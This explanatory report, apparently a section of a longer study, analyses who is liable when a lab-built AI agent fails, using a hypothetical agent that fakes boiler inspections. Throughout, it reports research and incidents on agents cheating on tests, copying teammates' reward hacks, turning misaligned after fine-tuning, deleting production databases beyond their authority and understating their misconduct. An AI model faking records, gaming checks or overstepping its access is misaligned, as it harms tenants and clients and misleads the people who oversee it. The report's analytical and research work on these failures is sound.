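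Gartner also forecasts that through 2028, fewer than 20% of these engagements will turn customers' recurring needs into features of the vendor's main product. If that is right, a lab could help one landlord discover that its agent needs a certificate check and then build the next landlord's agent without one. Amazon and Snowflake improved security for many customers at once by changing a default, which a lab can't do if it adds each fix only to one client's harness.

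Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* argues that large companies should eventually employ such engineers themselves, as Uber does. A community bank or a small housing company probably can't afford to. A company like that may do better to skip the last column of the table and pay the lab, or an independent firm, to keep running the tests for as long as the agent operates. The contract should then leave the duty to retest with whoever is paid. If nobody accepts that duty, the company should plan to turn the agent off on the day its model is retired.

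## Whether a failure can be traced to the model, the build or the client

A responsibility chart works best when people can tell which part of the agent failed, and much of the law also depends on knowing this. A lab that supplied a sound component can blame the design of the finished product, and a jury that divides damages between a lab and its client has to decide how much each contributed. Holding the client responsible for everything its agent does avoids the need to trace the failure, and European courts can presume some of what a claimant can't prove. Even then, the two companies may argue about the cause when they decide how much each should pay.

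The model caused the false boiler records if a different model, with the same harness and instructions, would not have made them. To blame the build or the client, an investigator makes the same comparison but changes only the harness or only the instructions. Researchers have run many comparisons like these since 2025, mostly on coding agents, and found large effects for all three, which makes it harder to trace a failure to a single cause.

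### The same tasks with different models

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One test measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

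Every model faced the same scenarios, so most of that nearly eightyfold difference probably comes from the models. If the boiler agent ran on a model near the bottom of the list, the housing company could reasonably say the lab sold it something unusually prone to cheating. Who chose the model would also matter. A lab's engineers will normally build on their own lab's model, while a Microsoft customer may have picked from several.

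The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a client could have avoided most of the cheating on this test by switching from one Google model to another.

A score like this can't show what happened in a particular run. The run that hurt someone may have involved cheating even if the model cheats in only 0.8% of tests, or a mistake rather than cheating even if it cheats in 62.8%. Courts face this problem in drug cases, where a claimant has to show both that a drug can cause an illness and that it caused this patient's illness. Gray Swan's results help only with the first of these.

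### The same model in different builds

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed how many copies of it worked on a job. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating one patient cost $4,000, so the program could not meet both goals, and the agents had to decide how much of each to give up.

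The researchers had either a single agent do the whole job or a manager agent divide it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that share was 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agents. The drop was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

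Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Those differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, able to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Reviewer agents, like those OpenAI's engineer proposed at BBVA, didn't reliably close the gap, though they may still be good at catching ordinary errors.

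Whoever designs the harness decides all this. If a lab's engineer gives bookings to one agent, records to another and letters to a third, there may be no agent whose job includes checking that an inspector visited. But the engineer can't easily predict how much a particular design will matter. When it worked in a team, Mythos Preview had the largest drop of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

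The way a harness presents earlier work can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that tricked the test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

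Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

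The boiler agent might similarly read its own old entries before it makes new ones. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt in 72 of 84 cases. So if the maintenance database accepted a false inspection entry in March, that entry could make another more likely in April. Vaid tested only programming problems, so it is a guess that agents behave the same way when keeping records, but an investigator should check.

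The effect of the record also depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites other research in which an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

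A harness can also make an agent more candid. OpenAI found in November 2026 that its newest models sometimes failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. It also found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

### When the build changes the model

Fine-tuning makes it harder to separate the model from the build, because the engineers who customise a model for a client also change how it behaves, and the changes can go well beyond the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer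 security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data with bad examples made models dishonest, including in areas the examples didn't cover.

Suppose the lab's engineers fine-tuned the boiler agent's model on the housing company's old inspection records, and clerks had been faking a few per cent of those records for years. The model might learn to fake records too. The company would have supplied the bad data, the engineers would have chosen to train on it unchecked, and the lab's original model would have been easy to corrupt. The damage may be repairable, because researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse this kind of damage. But someone would first have to detect it by testing the customised model on something other than scheduling.

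### The same model with a different target

Clients rarely ask for fraud, but they do set targets. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, tests how setting a machine's target affects people's honesty. Participants were paid according to the die rolls reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when a machine did the reporting and they set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

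A manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog is in a similar position, because the instruction doesn't mention lying and the manager doesn't have to think about it. But the experiment shows what people are willing to ask of a machine, and the boiler agent's manager may have wanted honest inspections.

Vaid's results suggest that an agent may need very little encouragement to cheat. Agents in teams cheated more than agents working alone even in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated once it was removed from theirs. The sentence was an ordinary description of how the work would be judged, much like telling the boiler agent that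 an inspection counts as complete once its status is "done".

Failures can also depend on an agent's permissions. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues built *ImpossibleBench* (2025) from coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated successful cheating but made honest work harder. The boiler agent is easier to fix because it doesn't need permission to close visits in order to book them.

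Agents may behave worse even without pressure to put business first. Srinivasan and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.1 write consulting proposals, some with neutral instructions and some with instructions that emphasised business. Teams of agents wrote less ethical proposals than single agents in both cases.

An experiment can show that an instruction changed an agent's behaviour, but not where the instruction came from. An instruction defining when a task is finished, for example, could have come from the client's operations manager, from a template that the lab's engineer used for another client, or from a meeting in which everyone agreed to it. To trace its source, an investigator needs dated drafts and the names of the people who edited them.

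### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigation usually begins with the agent's log. In failure attribution, a person or a program reads the log of a failed run to identify the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If several agents worked together, the one that took this step counts as responsible.

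Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. An algorithm designed the groups in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from a system designed by hand. Human experts discussed each failure until they agreed on its cause.

The simplest approach is to give a language model the whole log and ask what went wrong. In tests by Deng and colleagues, this identified the right agent about 62% of the time but the right step less than 18% of the time. Their method, DeFA, first works out which steps relied on which earlier ones. It then flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces where each error came from and what it affected. Finally, a model compares the suspect steps and assesses whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

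In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings and answered five when the correct number was six. The first agent had retrieved the right table, but a second agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step repeated the wrong total. DeFA attributed the error to the second agent, as the experts had.

DeFA's best results on the Who&When benchmark, among the highest published so far, are 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 52.7% in identifying the exact step. That would be useful to an engineer looking for a bug, who can check the suggested step and move on if it looks fine. It is weak evidence in a $15 million dispute, because the method picks the wrong step almost half the time.

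DeFA scores much higher on text runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, with 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know what caused each failure.

Deliberately inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple program that looks at which words appear in a step and can't compare one step with another. It still found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors in the two Who&When Pro systems that record their agents' reasoning. On another dataset, a similar program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of the failures that agents produced naturally. An expert witness who quotes a method's accuracy should therefore say which kind of failure it was tested on.

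Many mistakes also make no difference to the result. In experiments for *VERSE* (2026), 35.7% of inserted faults turned a successful run into a failure, but this varied from 0.4% to 99.2% depending on the type of fault. A long log may therefore contain several mistakes that changed nothing, and each company could blame the other's. *VERSE* also found that the kind of failure can be identified from a log far more reliably than its location. Its program's confidence scores were some guide to which answers were correct. When the score was above 0.85, which covered 45% of cases, the program was right about 95% of the time.

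Everyone can already find the decisive step in the boiler agent's failure, when it recorded a visit that never happened. The companies disagree about why it did that, and the possible reasons were all in place before the log began, so finding the step more accurately would not help much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as "sometimes the wrong causal unit".

Some researchers have started to trace failures beyond the agents, to the documents they consult. *TRACE* (2026) planted errors in such documents. In one test, the agent's instructions set the threshold for a payment rule at $50,000, while the company's policy set it at $25,000. The agent then sent a $45,000 invoice to the ordinary payments team instead of procurement. Tracing a failure to a document is more helpful in a dispute than tracing it to an agent, since somebody wrote the document and somebody should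 have updated it.

*POIROT* (2026) includes people among the possible causes of a failure. Its test involves a medical team made up of agents and hardware, and in one scenario a parent presses the team to give a child more sessions than the protocol allows. This is fairly similar to a manager demanding an empty backlog. Any of seven components can be at fault, alone or together, which gives 128 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 0.8% of the time.

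Experts may also reasonably disagree about a cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore introduces a dataset that keeps several experts' views of a failure instead of forcing them into one answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a named person make any decision that assigns responsibility to an organisation, even if software suggests the answer. In a dispute between a lab and its client, that person should work for neither.

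### Replaying the boiler agent

Replaying a failure gives a better idea of why it happened. An investigator restores the maintenance database, the inspectors' calendars and anything else the agent could see on the day, then runs the agent many times. The investigator then changes one part and runs the agent the same number of times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this differential testing, and warns that without checks on the test equipment, a measurement error can look like a fault in the model.

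Suppose the investigator runs each version of the boiler agent 200 times and gets these invented results:

| Change | Runs with a false record |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 |
| Use a different model | 2 |
| Require a certificate to close an inspection | 0 |
| Replace "clear the backlog" with "book what you can and list the rest" | 4 |

The housing company can say that a different model would have prevented 95% of the failures, the lab that a better instruction from the manager would have prevented 90%, and the tenant that a certificate requirement would have prevented all of them. All three are correct, but the figures add up to 285%, so a court can't simply turn them into shares of the damages.

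The figures overlap because the false records mostly depended on the combination of a model that would make them, a harness that allowed it and a target that encouraged it. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, is one way to divide such a joint effect. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If all three parts were strictly necessary, each would get a third.

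Equal thirds are rather arbitrary. The harness would get a third whether the missing safeguard would have taken an afternoon to build or a year. If the investigator counted the harness's prompts and permissions as separate necessary parts, each of the four parts would get a quarter, and the build's share would rise to half. A court still has to decide which company should have acted differently, and replay can help by showing which precautions would have worked. The tenant could use the third row as evidence that a cheap alternative design would have been safer.

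The row about the model also depends on which replacement the investigator chose. If the lab's expert picked Gemini 3.8 Flash and the client's expert picked GPT-6.2 Astra, they could easily reach opposite conclusions. A fairer comparison would use several similarly priced models that the company could realistically have chosen at the time.

### Random variation and retired models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may behave well in one run and badly in the next. If an agent makes a false record in 1.5% of runs, twenty replays have a 74% chance of showing nothing wrong. An investigator would need about 200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false record, and roughly 1,500 runs of each version to show reliably that a change reduced the rate from 1.5% to 0.5%.

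A replay also has to match the original starting conditions. Vaid's agents cheated far more when the shared record contained an accepted cheat, and they sometimes kept cheating on the next problem. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work on either problem. If the investigator cleans up the database before replaying the boiler agent, or starts a new conversation, the agent might not produce the false records again. The company that holds the logs has a large advantage in recreating these conditions.

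Model updates are an even bigger problem for tracing failures. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety overview.

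If the boiler agent ran on Sol but the investigator could only replay it on Astra, the failure might not recur, and the lab could truthfully say that it can't reproduce it. A client should therefore ask the lab to promise investigators access to the original version after retiring it for everyone else. Keeping an old model available for an occasional investigation should be much cheaper than serving it to every customer.

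The timing of an update can also provide evidence. If the agent worked properly for six months and the false records began in the week the lab replaced the model, the company would have good reason to suspect the new model. It would still have to check that nobody had changed a prompt or tightened a deadline that week.

### Replit, PocketOS and Kiro

Companies have already argued in public about agents that deleted things. The best-known cases didn't involve a lab's embedded engineers, but they show what each party is likely to say.

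In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin said the agent had ignored clear instructions to show him every change before making it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

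Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and didn't blame Lemkin. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also improved its system for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin and quoted documentation explaining that a rollback also covers database changes.

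The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment", but a model can write a plausible apology without any insight into why it acted. Models can also understate what they did wrong. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tests, and all five took forbidden shortcuts. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports. The institute used another model to look for cheating in the logs, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

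In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Several companies could have been at fault, since the agent came from Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full.

Railway explained that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. It extended the 48-hour window to the API and began to reconsider how much access each API token should give. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) interpreted this response as Railway accepting some of the blame, and reported seeing no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. One Tom's Hardware reader blamed PocketOS and asked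 why anyone would let an agent run the deletion command. Railway probably had the least influence over what the agent tried to do, but it could make such deletions reversible for all its customers.

The argument about Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, is more surprising, because Amazon made the agent, set its permissions and used it. The Decoder relays a Financial Times account based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

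Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The affected region was one of two in China, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. The Financial Times reported a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected its cloud business.

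The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Narrower permissions would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, and a less drastic fix would have done no harm even with the broad permissions. Amazon is right that the same permissions could cause trouble with any developer tool. But Kiro reportedly decided on its own to delete the environment, while an ordinary tool would do so only if a person or script told it to.

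Replit, Railway and Amazon all announced changes to permissions, databases or ways of undoing mistakes, and didn't mention changing a model in these announcements. That doesn't prove the models behaved acceptably, because a company can change a default in a few days while retraining takes longer, and Railway couldn't have retrained Claude.

No dispute over an agent built by a lab's embedded engineers appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of how well such agents behave, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's deployment companies are only months old and clients have good reasons not to disclose that an agent lied to their customers. Confidentiality clauses and private arbitration can also keep both sides' arguments secret for years. The first public case may therefore come from a regulator or from someone like the tenant, who never agreed to arbitrate.

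## Which division of liability gives each party reason to prevent failures

Tracing a failure to its cause is slow and sometimes impossible, but a rule about who pays can also change what companies do before anything goes wrong. Economists who study accident law focus mostly on this effect. In the boiler case, they would look at how each rule influences what the lab and the housing company do while the agent is being built, when false records are still easy to prevent.

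### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), law professor Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. If that party bears the loss, it will take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent and accept the remaining risk.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, compared this approach with Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. Under Hand's test, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. The court has to make that comparison itself. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was better placed to make the comparison and act on it, and make that party pay for the harm.

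If a lab only sells access to a model, the client is usually the party that can most easily prevent failures. If the lab and client build the agent together, the answer depends on the precaution, since adding a certificate requirement is easiest for the lab's engineer and phoning tenants is easiest for the housing company.

### When both companies should take precautions

Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia of law and economics, distinguish accidents that both sides can help prevent from those that only one side can prevent. The economist Steven Shavell analysed both kinds in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If one side always pays in full, the other has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell also separated how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A lab that is liable only for careless work has a reason to test each agent properly, but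 no reason to sell fewer risky ones.

Suppose the boiler agent has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would cost the housing company $12 million. The expected loss is $1.2 million. The lab could cut the chance of failure by 4 percentage points by spending $0.2 million on extra testing. The company could cut it by 3 points by spending $0.15 million on audits, such as phoning tenants. These figures are invented and leave out the tenant's claim for now.

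Testing prevents $0.48 million of expected loss and audits prevent $0.36 million, so both are worth paying for. Together they reduce the chance of failure to 3% and the expected loss to $0.36 million. The precautions cost $0.35 million, which brings the total expected cost to $0.71 million.

But each party compares the cost of its precaution with its share of the loss. The lab will spend $0.2 million to lower the risk by 4 percentage points only if it bears at least $5 million of the loss. The company's threshold is also $5 million, because it would spend $0.15 million to lower the risk by 3 points.

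| Lab's share of the $12 million | Company's share | Who takes precautions | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $12 million | Company | $0.99 million |
| $2 million | $10 million | Company | $0.99 million |
| $6 million | $6 million | Both | $0.71 million |
| $12 million | $0 | Lab | $0.92 million |

The lab would test under a $6 million liability cap but not under a $2 million one, because with the lower cap testing would save it only $80,000. Under the labs' standard formula, either cap could apply to the housing company, depending on whether its engineering fees count.

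The table is calculated as if the lab paid its share after every failure, but the company would first have to prove that the lab broke the contract. If it could do that only half the time, a $6 million cap would cost the lab an average of $3 million per failure, and the lab wouldn't test. It would test only if the company had at least an 83% chance of winning, which is unlikely when the lab promises so little in the contract.

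The company can also pay for the tests itself. If the lab's liability is capped at $2 million, the company bears $10 million, so testing saves it $0.4 million, twice what the tests cost. The cap then matters much less, provided the company knows which tests to ask for and can check that the lab ran them.

### Why no split works for a $9 million loss

If a failure cost $9 million, testing would prevent $0.36 million of expected loss and audits $0.27 million, so both would still be worthwhile. But each company would act only if it bore at least $5 million of the loss, so any split of the $9 million would leave at least one of them better off doing nothing.

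This is an example of a problem that Holmstrom (1981) analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* for people who produce something together. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works through the proof for a team whose members can see their total output but not each other's effort. Each member has the full incentive to work only if they gain a dollar for every dollar they add to the total. A team that shares out exactly what it earns can't do this for every member, because it has only one dollar to share for each dollar added.

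Losses work the same way. Suppose the lab bears half the loss and is considering a $10,000 test that would prevent $15,000 of expected loss. It will skip the test because it would save only $7,500 itself. The $12 million example avoids this problem because each company has only one possible precaution, which prevents losses of more than twice its cost. A lab that could choose how many tests to run would run too few whenever the client bore part of the loss.

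### Three ways to get both precautions

A court could base liability on the lab's conduct instead of splitting the loss. The lab would pay the full $9 million if it had skipped reasonable tests and nothing if it had run them. Skipping them would expose it to at least $0.63 million of expected liability, so it would test. The company would then expect to bear the full $9 million of any loss, so it would audit.

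This works only if the court can learn what the lab did and decide what a competent lab would have done, a standard that isn't yet settled for agents. The court may also have to find that testing would probably have prevented the failure. If the company audits, testing cuts the chance of failure from 7% to 3%, so it prevents four failures in seven. If the company doesn't audit, testing prevents only four in ten, and the lab can argue that the agent would probably have failed anyway. A client that neglects its own checks could therefore lose its claim against a lab that neglected testing.

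The companies could instead write the tests into their contract and require the lab to pay a fixed sum for skipping them, whether or not the agent fails. A sum of $0.3 million would be enough if skipped tests were always discovered. If an auditor would discover them only half the time, the sum would have to exceed $0.4 million. California courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, but $0.3 million should be defensible because an untested agent adds $0.36 million to the company's expected losses.

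An auditor can check the test plan, logs and results before launch without knowing what would cause a later failure. It is harder to judge whether the tests are any good. A lab could run all two hundred tests it had promised but make them easy to pass, so the client or an independent tester should write some of them.

The third way is to set a penalty larger than the loss. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of online notes on the theory, describes how an outsider can act as a "budget breaker", so that the team no longer has to divide exactly what it produces. After a failure that costs the client $9 million, the lab might pay $3.5 million to the client and $2 million to a regulator. The lab and the client would then each be $5.5 million worse off, enough for both to take precautions.

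The regulator would only need to know that the agent had failed and how much damage it caused. But the two companies would save $2 million between them by keeping the failure secret, and the boiler agent would already be hiding it from everyone else. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that such penalties don't generally produce the right amount of effort from people who dislike risk. A small housing company that could go bankrupt might refuse to use the agent.

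### Reputation, insolvency and the tenant

Reputation could make up for a low liability cap. If a publicly known failure would cost the lab another $3 million in lost sales, it would test even with a $2 million cap. Private arbitration weakens this incentive because it can keep failures secret.

If the lab can reuse the same tests for ten landlords, the cost of testing falls to $20,000 per landlord, and the lab needs to bear only $0.5 million of each landlord's loss to make testing worthwhile. This gives labs a good reason to build a library of tests instead of starting again with every client.

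Insolvency has the opposite effect. If the housing company has only $4 million, it can't lose more than that, so it would skip the audits even if the contract left it with the whole loss.

The example also leaves out the tenant. If the companies always had to pay the tenant's $3 million, the $9 million loss would become $12 million, and splitting it could work again. But the tenant may never learn that the inspection was fake. Suppose a better version of the tests costs $0.55 million and also cuts the chance of failure by 4 percentage points. In the original case, where the company itself loses $12 million, the better tests would prevent $0.48 million of expected loss to the company and $0.12 million to the tenant. They are worth running because the total, $0.60 million, exceeds their cost, but if the tenant never claims, the two companies would save money by skipping them.

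### Insurers are taking AI out of ordinary policies

Insurance can weaken all these incentives, because an insured company no longer bears the whole loss, but discounts for testing can restore them. If an insurer covered the lab's $6 million share, testing would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $0.24 million. The insurer could therefore offer a discount larger than the $0.2 million cost of testing, provided it was able to check the tests.

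So far, many American insurers have excluded AI instead. Ordinary policies used to cover some losses from AI because they didn't mention it, an arrangement known as "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares the change with insurers' retreat from silent cover for hacking two decades ago. Lyons adds that AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times, a risk that is hard to price with so few past claims.

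The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published three versions of an exclusion for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a company's products and finished work. Its text, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system or model able to create content or responses, including text and code. A language model that writes inspection records fits that definition.

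How far "arising out of" extends is less clear. The tenant's lawyers could argue that the injury arose out of a faulty boiler, and the insurer could reply that the boiler was still faulty only because of the false record. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, quoted in Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, warns that the exclusion could apply even if a contractor used AI for a single estimate.

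Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. They covered every state except Minnesota. These are records of filings with regulators, so they don't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin says the filings are probably a prelude to wider use.

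Some exclusions are broader. Jones Day (2026) quotes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any loss attributable to the use of AI, and its definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are generally clarifying their policy wording instead of adding AI exclusions, though some executives are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies at once.

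### Which policy would pay for the boiler agent?

If the housing company's general liability policy has no AI exclusion, it is the obvious policy to claim the tenant's $3 million under. The other losses are harder to insure.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's general liability | The tenant's claim against the company | An exclusion such as CG 40 47 |
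| Company's cyber policy | Investigating and restoring the records | The agent used access it was given |
| Company's professional liability | Claims from building owners who paid it to manage inspections | An exclusion such as Berkley's |
| Lab's technology errors and omissions | The company's claim against the lab | The company must first show that the lab is liable |
| Lab's product liability | The tenant's claim against the lab | An exclusion such as CG 35 08 |

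Cyber insurance usually pays after a defined event, such as unauthorised access or a security failure. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that an agent may have valid credentials and permission to use the system, so its actions may not count as such an event. A poor decision within the agent's authority may look more like a professional mistake. The boiler agent's false entries probably wouldn't qualify unless the agent had bypassed an access restriction.

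The lab's technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in technical work, is the best fit for the company's $12 million loss. The law firm Fenwick notes that such policies could traditionally cover liability for software failures. But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes to others, so if the contract caps the lab's liability at $2 million, its insurer will not pay the company more than that, however large the policy. The company would need its own insurance for the rest.

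The housing company's insurance may not cover its promise to indemnify the lab, because many liability policies exclude at least some debts that a company owes only because of a contract. A client should show its insurer the indemnity before signing it.

Morgan Lewis advises companies to log an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. Li, an actuary, names limited records and unpredictable behaviour as the two main difficulties in insuring agents in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, so better logs might also make insurance easier to buy.

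### Insurance written for agents

Several insurers and startups now sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that these policies have coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. A policy with a $2 million limit would cover less than a seventh of the $15 million boiler loss.

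If the hypothetical 10% chance of failure applied to one year, an insurer covering the whole $12 million would expect to pay $1.2 million in claims without precautions and $0.36 million with both. At the premiums PYMNTS reports, the insurer could probably afford to cover the agent only with both precautions in place.

The insurer Cowbell launched an AI agent policy for small and mid-sized companies in November. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as cover for situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies. Cowbell (2026) also advertises a cyber policy for companies with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion that expressly covers AI incidents and pays up to $10 million. This is the seller's description, so a buyer should check whether an "incident" includes a false record that the agent had permission to write.

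The startup Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, an insurer like Harbor could prevent the false records by blocking any closure without a certificate. Monitoring would also give it the evidence it needs to price the policy.

Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies haven't bought an insurance policy specifically for AI. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, but her claim is plausible for a market this new.

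### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, compared the standard to airbags, because drivers pay less to insure a car that has them and a company whose agent passes the audit could get better insurance terms. Such a discount could pay for the lab's tests.

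The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It requires an audit every year and technical retesting every quarter, which could catch a model update that makes an agent worse. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while an auditor such as Schellman collects evidence and writes reports.

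Some of the controls address problems that are likely in co-built agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements to name who is accountable if false outputs cause customers serious financial loss, and to document which changes need approval. An auditor can easily check that these documents exist, but the client needs the test results to see whether the agent invents inspections when it can't clear a backlog.

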